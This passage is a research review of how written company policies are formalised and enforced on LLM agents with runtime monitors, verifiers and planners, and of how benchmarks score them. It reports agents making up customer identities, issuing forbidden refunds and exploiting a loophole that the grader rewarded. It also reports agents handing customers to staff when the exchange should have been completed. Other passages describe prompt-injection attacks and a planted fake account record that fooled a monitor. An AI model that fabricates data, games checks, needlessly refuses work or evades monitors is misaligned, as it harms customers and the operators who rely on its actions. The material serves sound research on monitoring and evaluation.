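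Results on harder problems are less clear. Rosa and colleagues also tested problems involving time and quantities such as fuel, with goals such as the lowest total cost. Between 93% and 100% of the final files passed all the automatic checks, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference. This comparison is strict because only the names of objects may differ, while the facts and cost formula must be the same. On Planetarium, all the final files from Opus 4.7 without an example were correct, but only 77% passed the strict comparison. The low figures therefore understate how many of the harder files were correct, and nobody has measured by how much.

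A company translating a new task has no reference file. Rosa and colleagues used a second language model as a critic to compare the translated file with the description. They checked 24 of the critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. In the other 11, the critic had accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones. The main experiments used the older GPT-4.1-mini, so a newer critic may do better.

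Planetarium is also an easy test in some respects. Its descriptions come from templates, and *PDDLCoder* (2026) notes that Planetarium covers only three classical domains and supplies the domain file. That file already defines which actions exist and what they do, and working this out may be the hardest part for a new business.

### Sentences with more than one reading

Rules about order and time pose a different problem, because people often disagree about what a sentence means. For *nl2spec*, Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023) collected 36 sentences that five experts thought would be hard for a language model to translate into temporal logic. At least nine were ambiguous, including "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The expert meant that b should hold immediately or one step later, but the model's formula required it exactly two steps later.

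Their system makes such misreadings easier to find by splitting the translation into pieces and showing the user which phrase each fragment of the formula came from. The user corrects a fragment, and the model translates the sentence again with that correction. Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, got 16 of the 36 sentences right at first, and 31 after at most three rounds of corrections. The other five needed translation by hand, including the seemingly simple "Once a happened, b won't happen again."

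The researchers made the corrections knowing which formula each expert had intended. The experiment shows that the dialogue can repair an error once somebody notices it. A shop manager who has never seen temporal logic may not notice an error, although a phrase paired with a short piece of the formula is easier to check than the whole formula.

Another way to simplify the task is to replace the specific terms in each sentence with placeholders, so that the model has to learn only the logical structure. "Authenticate before reading" and "confirm before paying" then have the same form. Chen, Gandhi and colleagues took this approach in *NL2TL* (2023) and published 28,000 pairs of sentences and formulas. The placeholders still have to be linked to real events, and that step can fail too. The *NeuroSTAR* system (2026) scored 96.4% and 100% on two sets of strictly filtered sentences, but its main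 limitation in formalising driving laws was a lack of basic terms for what the laws describe.

NeuroSTAR has several generators write formulas for the same sentence, uses automata to find where the formulas differ, and guides the generators towards a common answer. Before the tests, the researchers removed 48% of the existing benchmark data because it was ambiguous or inconsistent. High scores on the remaining sentences therefore apply to rules with one clear reading, but companies don't filter their policies this way before an agent has to follow them.

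### Whole policy documents

Amazon Web Services sells a service, Automated Reasoning checks, that formalises a company's policy and checks a chatbot's answers against the formal version. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works. A language model splits the document into passages and the passages into statements, then translates each statement into variables and rules. The service merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and combines all the rules.

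In one example, a park charges $50 for entry, with 25% off in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. Visitors can also buy credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission, but using them limits the discount to 25%. A chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that this is not enough for a low-season visit. The price without credits is $35.75, so the answer looks right, and two Claude models accepted it. A solver using a formal version of the rules found that buying $9 worth of credits brings the total down to $35.34, which the senior can afford.

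This kind of hierarchical decomposition keeps each translation short, but it can separate a rule from its exception. A Ryanair refund policy first stated that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated were not entitled to a refund, then later listed exceptions, such as being denied boarding. The program translated both parts as absolute rules, so a passenger who was denied boarding both was and was not entitled to a refund. The solver detected this contradiction when someone asked about such a passenger.

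The airline's policy offered refunds for delays of at least five hours, but did not make clear whether passengers who waited and then flew anyway could claim one. Formalizing the policy could not settle this, because either reading gives a consistent set of rules and only the airline knows which one it intended.

### How researchers look for wrong translations

A solver can prove that two formulas are equivalent, but not that a formula matches what a person meant. Each of the following checks therefore compares the translation with something else, such as another translation, a set of examples or a person's reaction. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system that translates both a program and its requirements before proving anything. The paper does not call the result end-to-end verification, partly because the solver cannot confirm that the translated requirements match what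 was meant.

In Amazon's service, three language models each translate the chatbot's answer. The service approves the answer only if all three translations support the same claim and the claim follows from the policy. In a test of 1,689 decisions, this requirement cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169. An and colleagues report that "soundness", the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, rose from 98.4% to 99.4%. A service that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. Among approvals alone, the error rate fell only from 7.8% to 5.6%. Much of the improvement came from approving fewer answers, which suits a company that can pass the remaining questions to staff.

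Models can also make the same mistake as one another. In *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), experts judged translations of 20 cloud security rules, and the most common translation was unsafe for five of them. A translation is unsafe if it allows more than the rule was meant to allow. For example, a rule that every request to a payment service must be authenticated could be translated into a formula that accepts any valid credential, a stricter one that requires certificates from both sides, or an even stricter one that also requires a token issued for payments. If the rule was meant to require certificates from both sides, the first formula would be unsafe.

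Their method uses a solver to order the candidates by strictness. It starts from a strict candidate that a language model judges sufficient, and moves to a looser one only if the model judges that the additional requests it allows would still comply. None of the 20 selections was unsafe. In a further 152 cases the researchers confirmed three unsafe selections, and there may be more, because they inspected only cases that another model had flagged. They also proved in Lean that the method never selects a formula that is too loose, but the proof assumes that the language model's individual judgements are correct.

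**Translating back.** Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translate a formula back into English, formalise that English again and check whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tested this on two Texas legal codes. A mismatch shows that one of the steps went wrong, but a match is weaker evidence because both formulas can be wrong in the same way. In the record-reading example, the wrong formula becomes "the agent authenticates the customer and reads the record at some point", which translates back into the same wrong formula.

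*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles a written policy into checks on an agent's tool calls. A language model extracts candidate rules five times, and the system keeps only those that most attempts agree on. An ordinary program also inspects each candidate for faults that can be detected without understanding the policy. When given the retail policy from *τ²-Bench*, the model turned the instruction to authenticate customers first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication. The rule also blocked the two look-up tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past the first step.

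Other candidates depended on information that the tool never receives, or required approval just to look up a flight. The program repaired or rejected 37% of the candidates for the airline policy and 13% for the retail policy. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a similar check for rules that contradict each other. These programs find rules that cannot work, but they can miss rules that work and are still wrong.

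**Test traces.** Yu and colleagues replay the compiled rules on recordings of an agent that ran without them. A phone company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule did the opposite and banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. The replay flagged this rule because it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in recordings of successfully completed tasks. Replay works well for finding rules that are too strict. A rule that is too loose blocks nothing, so replay can catch it only if somebody has labelled examples of what it should have stopped.

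Amazon's service uses a solver to generate test cases from the formal policy, each with the verdict that the policy implies. A person then checks whether each verdict is the intended one, as with the table of traces above. This check has the same coverage problem as testing, because the translation may be wrong in cases that nobody reviews.

Only human reviewers can know what the company meant by its rules, but they need something readable. Amazon's program turned a 274-page document into 1,467 rules, which few people would read carefully. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that describes in readable form which requests a cloud permission policy allows. In the user study, it raised reviewers' accuracy on the hardest task from 39% to 93%. The tool computes its description from the policy itself, which matters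 because the researchers found that language models explained policies fluently but got details of their meaning wrong.

### Whether narrow policies are good enough in practice

A company may not need a proof that the formal translation of its rules matches what it intended. A refund policy, for example, covers a limited set of actions, and staff can read all the resulting rules and correct mistakes as they appear. Soteria, a monitor covered in the next section, relies on specifications that people checked by hand.

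The results from NOMOS support this view. NOMOS compiled the airline policy into ten rules and the retail policy into five. Without these rules, 66.3% of the airline agent's state-changing calls, such as bookings and cancellations, broke a policy clause that the researchers had encoded for scoring. With the rules, the share fell to 2.6%, and in retail it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The compiled rules did not perform significantly worse than 16 handwritten rules, but the test was too small to show that the two sets were equally good.

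These rates cover only the encoded clauses, and people had done some of the formalising in advance. The model could choose only from a fixed set of conditions, such as "the ticket is basic economy", each backed by code that somebody had written. The checks do not show that a condition means the same as the clause it stands for. Yu and colleagues found that their rule against modifying basic economy flights was broader than the sentence it came from.

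Human review also improved Amazon's results. After several hours of work on the Ryanair policy, wrong approvals on 62 test questions fell from two to none, and the service approved 20 of the 44 correct answers, up from 11. About a third of the questions were not used in the revision. These results are encouraging for a single policy, but 62 questions are too few to rule out an error rate of a few per cent.

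Models can also cope with informal language when the vocabulary is fixed. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 goals from employees of their company, most of them written by people who had never used PDDL. Six models from 2025 handled between 92% and 96% of the goals correctly when given the domain file. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the available terms, so the right answer was to decline, but each model wrote a formula for two to four of these 45. Such errors were much more common with an early version of the prompt, before the researchers added reasons why a goal might be impossible to express.

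For a company policy, that kind of error is worse than a refusal. If the policy allows refunds only for "damaged" goods and the database records only whether a parcel was opened, a model might translate "damaged" as "opened". The resulting rule would be grammatical and pass every consistency check, but the wrong customers would get refunds.

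## Experiments on blocking unsafe actions while an agent runs

A runtime monitor can enforce a rule once someone has formalised it. Since 2025, researchers have tried this on LLM agents, mostly in simulated customer service. Monitors avoid the problem of scale, but they still need a good specification and accurate information about the environment. The experiments show that monitors can stop the violations they detect, but the results differ on whether a blocked agent goes on to finish its task.

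### Shielding

The idea of blocking unsafe actions while an agent runs came from research on agents that learn by trial and error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues computed a program called a shield from a temporal-logic rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield either offers the agent only safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. The agent can then learn without breaking the rule, as long as the model is accurate.

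A shield also blocks actions that break no rule themselves but make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a robot moves one metre a minute and uses one unit of charge a minute, even when it stands still. It must never run out of charge away from its charger. If the robot is 4 metres from the charger with 5 units left, the shield blocks it from moving another metre away, because it would then be 5 metres away with 4 units and would run out before it got back.

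To determine which actions a shield should block, a program starts with the forbidden states. It adds every state from which the environment could force a violation no matter what the agent does, and repeats this until no states are left to add. The shield then blocks any action that could lead to a state in this set.

This calculation needs a model of how the environment responds, and no one has a model that predicts what a customer will type next. Most monitors for LLM agents therefore check only whether the proposed call breaks a rule now. Such a monitor would have let Rossi's agent exchange the keyboard, even though doing so ruled out exchanging the thermostat.

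### Rules, solvers and forecasts

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In its example, a parent asks an agent to send $100 to their son Bob, but the agent might one day pick a new employee with the same name. The rule's trigger is a transfer, its condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and its response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action instead, or have a language model reconsider.

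AgentSpec prevented unsafe actions in more than 90% of tests with agents that run code. It stopped every hazardous action in ten categories of tasks for simulated robots and every traffic violation in the driving scenarios, with delays of a few milliseconds. People wrote the rules for those tests by hand. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the robots, about 96% of the actions they flagged were hazardous, but they missed 29% of the hazards. Someone also has to program the check for each condition, such as whether a recipient is family.

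Agent-C, by Kamath and colleagues, uses the solver Z3 to check each proposed tool call against the trace so far. Agent-C looks up any stored data that the rules mention, and Z3 then searches for a way to continue the trace that satisfies every rule. If there is none, the model has to produce another call. After a set number of failures, Agent-C runs no tool and gives the model an error message.

Agent-C can rewind the text to just before the faulty call when it uses an open-weight model, whose internal probabilities it can access. With a commercial model, it has to resend the whole prompt.

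Agent-C therefore rejects a payment made without an earlier confirmation, because no later step can fix the omission, but accepts a payment whose receipt could still follow. The solver checks only whether a receipt is logically possible, not whether the receipt service is working, so this check has less lookahead than a shield.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace satisfies the rules before a call that Agent-C returns, it still satisfies them afterward. The proof is short because the program can return a call only after the solver has accepted it. Ferrando (2026) explains in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that this kind of blocking works in a real system only if every action that has an effect passes through the checkpoint, nothing changes between the check and the action, and the block holds even when the monitor crashes or runs out of time.

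In tests on τ-bench, compliance with the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the safe success rate rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, gained much more on the retail tasks, rising from 25.5% to 53.3%. AgentSpec raised the same model's score to 37.4%, while DynaGuard, which uses a language model as the judge, lowered it to 9.6%.

In one of the adversarial tests, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the card used for the purchase. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund against its instructions, but Agent-C compared the account with the stored order and blocked it. The policy also allows refunds to an existing gift card, but the formula only checks that the payment method's name contains "gift_card", not that the card already exists.

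Two other systems try to restore the shield's ability to look ahead by learning how the agent behaves. A team that includes AgentSpec's developers published ProbGuard in October 2026. According to *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), ProbGuard adds a learned Markov chain to rules like AgentSpec's. A Markov chain lists the situations an agent can be in and the probability of moving from each one to the next.

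Suppose when a customer refused to give an email address, past agents asked for a name and postcode 40% of the time and made up an identity 60% of the time. Of those that asked, 10% made up an identity later. The chance of a violation after the refusal is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 64%. A monitor set to intervene when this chance exceeds 50% would do so before the agent had done anything wrong. It would also interrupt the 36% of runs that would have had no violation, and it could not predict an attack unlike anything in its data.

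*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) models the agent's behavior as a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choices from their uncertain results, and updates the model while the agent works. A model checker then calculates, for example, how likely the agent is to succeed or how many more steps it will need. In the demonstration, after forming a hypothesis, a program-repair agent next searched the code 75% of the time and looked for similar function calls the other 25%.

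AgentGuard reports the highest probability of success that any sequence of choices could achieve, so its forecast is optimistic for an agent that chooses badly. Developers must also define the situations by hand. The paper is a proof of concept and does not measure whether the forecasts prevented any harm.

### The Verifier Tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures how checking affects an agent's results, using 2,970 simulated conversations. Two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, each attempted τ-bench's 50 airline and 115 retail tasks three times in each of three designs.

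The simplest design let the model call tools directly. In a second design, the same model acted as a planner, an actor that proposed each action, and a verifier that approved or rejected it. A third design also included the company's rules in the verifier's prompt. After a rejection, the actor read the verifier's objection and tried again. After three rejections in one turn, the system carried out the latest proposal anyway.

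A script then checked every run for three kinds of violation: acting before identifying the customer, making a change without an explicit "yes", and using made-up details such as a customer number. The table compares the simplest design with the one whose verifier had access to the rules. Figures are percentages of runs.

| Model and tasks | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, verifier with rules | Safe success, verifier with rules |
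|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

The highest safe success rate across all designs was 5.3%, for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks with the verifier that lacked the rules. Checking hardly changed how many tasks the agents completed. The "tax" in the title refers to the extra tokens used. The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many, partly because they also had a planning step.

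Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden proposals, with the highest rate for GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks. However, the audit found made-up details in 93.7% of that model's retail runs, so the two figures almost certainly measure different things.

A possible explanation is that the verifier's prompt told the model to approve every tool that searches for a customer, since an agent needs those tools to identify anyone. In the paper's main example of a violation, from a run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details. The agent searched for "John Doe" at postcode 12345 instead, the search succeeded, and the run counted as a completed task. A verifier that followed its prompt would have approved that search.

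Accepting the last proposal after three rejections had little effect on the results. It happened in only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier, and when the researchers counted those runs as failures, the number of successes fell by one.

The paper has only weak evidence for its conclusion that agents rarely find a permitted alternative after a block, though this may be true of these models. Among runs without technical errors, 18.7% succeeded when the verifier rejected something, against 21.3% when it rejected nothing. Only a few of the rejections concerned safety rules. GPT-OSS-20B recovered from eight of 25 such cases on the airline tasks and from none of three on the retail tasks.

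The check worked in one airline run, where a customer insisted on a full refund for a flight they said was booked "10 hours ago". The record showed an earlier booking date and a ticket that did not qualify for a refund. The agent was about to issue the refund when the verifier flagged it. The agent then explained the policy and transferred the customer to a human.

### Soteria's plans

He et al. argue against blocking on the grounds that a blocked agent doesn't know what to do next and so fails. Their system, Soteria, instead gives the agent a plan that a program has already checked. In customer service, Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer says something, because no complete plan exists at the start.

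For a request to cancel reservation RES123, the language model might write:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate the hours since booking.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, go to step 4. Otherwise end with "not permitted".
4. Cancel the reservation and end with "done".

The airline also requires the agent to check that the customer has not already flown any part of the trip, and this plan omits that check. Soteria finds the omission with Dafny, an automatic program verifier. Soteria translates the plan into a program and adds imaginary logs of the calls that the rules mention. Dafny must then prove that, however the program ends, each cancellation in the log follows a check on the same reservation, and that the check found no flown flights.

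| Ending | Cancellations in the log | Flown-flight checks in the log | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "done" | 1 | 0 | broken |
| "not permitted" | 0 | 0 | satisfied |

The proof fails at "done", and the language model receives the failed rule with a request to repair the plan. It can add the check after step 1, but the new plan must also stop if the check shows that the customer has already flown, because the rule depends on the result. No tool has run yet, so there is nothing to undo.

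Dafny also checks that the plan can't get stuck and that each call meets the tool's requirements. To keep plans short, Soteria has a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as refunds. With the library, 65 of 68 plans passed within the permitted retries, compared with 38 of 60 without it. When a plan doesn't pass, Soteria uses the best partly verified version.

The agent may still depart from its plan, so a monitor checks every call against the same formulas. If the agent tried to cancel without the flown-flight check, the monitor would block the call and report the missing step. A monitor alone would also have caught this mistake. The plan has the advantage of covering later steps, including those the rules require after an action. The plan can't cover requests the agent hasn't received yet, such as one about a thermostat that Rossi mentions only after the keyboard exchange.

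He et al. tested Soteria on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-Bench and on 43 long tasks from Toolathlon, which involve files, documents and a command line. They compared it with an unguarded agent and three other monitors, including AgentSpec. The table gives percentages of tasks, and "best rival" is the highest result among those four.

| Tasks and model | Completed, no guard | Safe success, best rival | Safe success, Soteria |
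|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Airline, Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 | 36.0 | 62.0 |
| Airline, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0 | 30.0 | 70.0 |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0 | 56.0 | 88.0 |
| Retail, GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Retail, Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7 | 38.6 | 45.6 |
| Retail, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6 | 31.6 | 56.1 |
| Retail, Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 90.4 |
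| Toolathlon, GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| Toolathlon, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

The paper claims that Soteria allowed no violations and raised safe success by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points over the best rival. The results support that range in all 12 comparisons. But both Claude models completed fewer Toolathlon tasks with Soteria than with no guard. Opus 4.6 completed 8 of 43 tasks with Soteria and 13 without a guard.

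Many of the Toolathlon violations were lapses in good practice rather than harmful actions. One rule requires the agent to reread every file it writes, so an agent that produced a correct file without rereading it would not count as a safe success. A company that cared only about the finished files would have been better off using Opus 4.6 without the guard.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. The researchers repeated the airline experiment five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three attempts at each plan instead of eight. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the main airline test, using Soteria with this model cost about four times as much per task as using no guard. On Toolathlon, where one plan serves the whole task, using Soteria cost less than using no guard for every model.

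### What "no violations" means

Soteria's monitor enforces 98 formulas, and the researchers used the same 98 to count violations. For rules that forbid a call, a working monitor blocks every call that would count as a violation, so the result of zero tests only whether the program has bugs. Other rules require a later step, such as rereading a file. The monitor can't make an agent take that step, so zero violations of these rules is some evidence that the plans helped.

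The researchers also corrected some wrongly encoded formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. These changes probably improved the formulas, but they mean the researchers set part of the standard after seeing how the agents behaved.

More importantly, Soteria's formulas refer only to tool calls. A customer's typed "yes" is not a tool call, so Soteria's claim does not cover getting confirmation before a change, a requirement that Sah and colleagues included in their audit.

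In another example, an agent without a guard upgraded a reservation to business class because business tickets can be cancelled, then cancelled it without checking whether any of its flights had already been flown. The benchmark's own grader gave the agent full marks. He et al. describe the upgrade as a workaround that the policy does not permit. Yet one of their two cancellation formulas accepts any reservation that an earlier look-up shows as business class. An agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and checked for flown flights could satisfy both.

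The number of completed tasks is better evidence because the benchmarks' own graders judge completion without using the formulas. Soteria completed more tasks than every rival in seven of the 12 comparisons, tied with the best in three and lost in two. The largest gain was for Opus 4.6 on the retail tasks. Without a guard, this model often gathered all the information and then handed the customer to a human instead of making the exchange. The plan specified which change to make. All models with an adjustable reasoning setting ran at a low one, so an unguarded model at a higher setting might reduce Soteria's lead.

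The paper's component tests on airline tasks do not show how much the proofs contributed. Verifying the plans raised safe success from 44% to 46% with GPT-5.4-mini and left it at 32% with Gemini 3 Flash. Adding the sub-plans raised the rates to 50% and 38%, and adding the monitor raised them to 60% and 62%. The researchers did not test the monitor without a plan, so it might have achieved much of the improvement alone.

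### Why the two experiments disagree

In *The Verifier Tax*, checking left safe success close to zero, while Soteria raised it to as much as 90%. But the results of the two experiments already differed without any blocking. Agents without a verifier reached 0.0% to 2.6% safe success in *The Verifier Tax*, while unguarded agents in the Soteria experiment reached 20% to 52% on airline and retail tasks.

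| | The Verifier Tax | Soteria |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | two small open-weight models | four commercial models |
| Checker | a prompted language model | a program that evaluates formulas |
| After repeated rejections | the last proposal goes through | forbidden calls stay blocked |
| Help after a block | the verifier's objection | the reason and the remaining steps of a plan |
| Violations counted | missing identification, missing confirmation, made-up details | breaches of the enforced formulas |

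The gap between the unguarded agents most likely comes from the model and the definition of a violation. An agent that makes up a customer's details in most runs will score close to zero under an audit that counts this as a violation. Blocking may then have failed to help because the verifier had instructions to approve the searches involved; letting the last proposal through explains almost nothing.

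Agent-C's results suggest that a plan is not essential. It has no plan, but its checker is a program that blocks every forbidden call. On the retail tasks that Sah and colleagues used, it more than doubled the safe success of Qwen3-32B, an open model not much larger than GPT-OSS-20B. Like Soteria, it applied formulas that its own developers had written.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents can recover after a block. It tested a shield in simulated missions such as casualty evacuation. In one scenario, an aircraft under medical protection carries ammunition, which only the free-text part of the manifest mentions. Each of the agent's four calls looks acceptable alone, but the flight as a whole breaks the rules. A planner that didn't know the rules broke them in most missions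 without the shield and in none with it. With the shield, four out of five missions with a refused action still ended in a permitted outcome.

An experiment could settle the question by giving the same tasks to a small model and a strong one. Each model would run with no guard, with a prompted verifier, with a monitor that evaluates formulas, and with that monitor plus a plan. People who had not seen the formulas would judge whether the traces followed the written policy, including whether the customer had agreed. If GPT-OSS-20B improved with the monitor alone, the prompted verifier would be the main weakness. If it improved only with a plan, He and colleagues would be right that agents need guidance after a block. If it never improved, the model would be too weak for any of these methods.

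### False alarms

A monitor can also lower an agent's success rate by blocking acceptable actions. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, estimated how often this might happen by replaying recorded runs through the monitor MonPoly, without running any agent. They wrote five general rules that each require approval for one type of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing devices or settings.

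In GPT-4o's runs on AgentDojo, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of the harmless runs (36 of 123). With so few harmless runs, the true false-alarm rate could be from 22% to 38%. False alarms matter most when attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs were successful attacks, the rules would flag about 70 of them along with 2,900 harmless runs. The researchers consider the rules suitable for choosing which runs humans should review, but not for blocking actions.

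The flagging rates varied widely by type of task. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, because those tasks involve moving money. In the travel tasks, the figures were 16.5% and 11.1%.

Kekatos and colleagues trace most of the problem to the recordings. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, because the user sends only one message, at the start. A rule that requires approval therefore flags every action of a risky type and gives the same verdicts as a simple list of keywords. The recordings also lack times, the state of the data before and after each action, and any mark of which actions can be undone, so they can't be used to test a rule such as "the customer agreed within the last 24 hours". Benchmark recordings can include approvals, since 52.5% of 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs contain the customer's permission before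 a change.

More specific rules did better. One flagged a transfer only if the recipient had never appeared as a payer or payee in the account's records. It cut false alarms in the banking tasks from 44% under the general rule about money to 24%, but the share of attacks caught also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

The specific rule is again vulnerable to untrusted text, because an attacker may be able to write to the history that the monitor reads. When the researchers planted a line that looked like an account record and named the attacker, the rule stopped flagging 94% of the transfers it had flagged before. They then changed the rule to accept a name only if it came from a look-up the agent had actually made. The planted line no longer worked, and the rule caught as many attacks as before with no additional false alarms. An attacker who controls the look-up service could still get past it.

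False alarms also arise when a monitor treats any change as dangerous. Zheng and colleagues tested this in a database by changing a record between the agent's decision and its action. Some changes, such as a failed validation, made the action unsafe, while others, such as a new audit note, were harmless. One check blocked the action if anything in the database had changed, so it stopped the action in all the harmless cases. A check on the record's version number stopped it in 80% of them. A third check re-examined the safety conditions and stopped it in none of the harmless cases. This check led to safe completion in 74.4% of all trials, compared with 29.0% and 38.1% for the other two.

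The version check was also less safe when it relied on the language model to supply the version number. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini gave a different number from the one it had seen. Sometimes the wrong number matched the new version of a record that had become unsafe, and the action went through. In the same tests, no unsafe action got past the check when the scaffold kept the number.

Ferrando describes how blocking an action can cause a later false alarm. Suppose an agent requests a payment before the customer confirms it, and the monitor blocks the request. The customer then confirms, and the agent requests the payment again. A monitor with the rule "never request an unconfirmed payment" has recorded a violation and will reject every later request, including this valid one. The monitor should instead check the new request against the actions that took effect. Clearing its memory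 after each block would not work, because that could also erase the customer's confirmation or a later withdrawal of it.

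## Benchmarks and what their scores show

Most of the success rates in the previous section come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a grader that decides whether an agent has completed each one. Two of the seven problems affect every benchmark. Test coverage is a problem because real use includes cases outside the set, and specification is a problem because grading requires a definition of success.

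### Searching for rare failures

Ordinary testing can easily miss rare catastrophic failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with two kinds of neural agent at DeepMind. One drove a simulated racing car and failed if the car hit a wall. The other kept a simulated human body standing and failed if the body fell over. After about 300,000 training episodes (runs from start to finish), a typical standing agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who chose starting positions at random would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall.

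The researchers wanted a network that could predict from the starting conditions how likely the agent was to fail. But the finished agent failed too rarely for a network to learn from it. They therefore used records from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed much more often, and assumed that it had failed in related ways. The search then repeats three steps until it finds a failure:

1. Draw many starting conditions at random.
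2. Score each one with the predictor, which costs almost nothing.
3. Run the agent only from the condition with the highest score.

| | Random testing | Directed search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: episodes to find a failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving: time | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Standing: episodes to find a failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Standing: time | 77 hours | 6 minutes |
| Driving: episodes to estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
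| Standing: episodes to estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The first four rows give the median of five agents. The times exclude training the predictor, which took 5 minutes for driving and 70 for standing. A simpler search, which replayed the starting positions that had caused falls during training, also beat random testing in most cases. It found no failures for one standing agent, which had learned to cope with those positions but still fell from others.

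The last two rows concern the harder task of estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. A search that favours dangerous positions finds failures more often than random runs would, so the tester has to correct for that. Suppose 1% of positions are dangerous and the agent falls from one in ten of them, so the true failure rate is 0.1%. A thousand random runs would produce one fall on average, and more than a third of the time they would produce none. If the tester instead starts half of the runs from dangerous positions, those 500 runs produce about 50 falls. Dangerous positions are then 50 times as common as in reality, so each fall counts as one fiftieth. The 50 falls therefore count as one fall in 1,000 runs, which matches the true rate.

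The directed search can also help a developer choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the standing agent. In random testing, 36 of them never fell, so the results could not be used to rank those 36. The version chosen using the directed search was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing.

The method is harder to apply to LLM agents. A program could record the starting conditions of the car and the body as numbers, but an LLM agent starts from text. Outsiders also rarely have records of a model's earlier versions. Many searches therefore rely on people who write attacks, a practice called red teaming. The security company Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long contest with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times.

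Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, includes results from a newer contest. Between 0.3% and 11.4% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Even at 0.3%, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

### What a clean record proves

Random testing has the advantage of simple statistics. If an agent fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. After n clean runs, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, which gives the earlier limit of 1% for 300 clean runs.

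An agent that completes a task 90% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of completing it eight times in a row. Yao and colleagues measure this consistency in τ-bench with pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of k attempts. In 2024, agents using GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and their pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^k scores, which measure the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all k attempts. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of attempts. The first always completes nine of ten tasks and always fails the tenth, so its pass^8 is 90%. The second has a 90% chance of success on every task, so its pass^8 is 43%. A company could have staff handle the tasks the first agent always fails, but it could not predict which of the second agent's attempts would fail.

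The estimate of pass^8 from ten attempts at a task is the share of all possible groups of eight attempts that contain no failure. If nine of the ten attempts succeeded, only 9 of the 45 groups leave out the failed one, so the estimate is 20%. The estimate for a single task is very rough, and the benchmark averages the estimates over all tasks.

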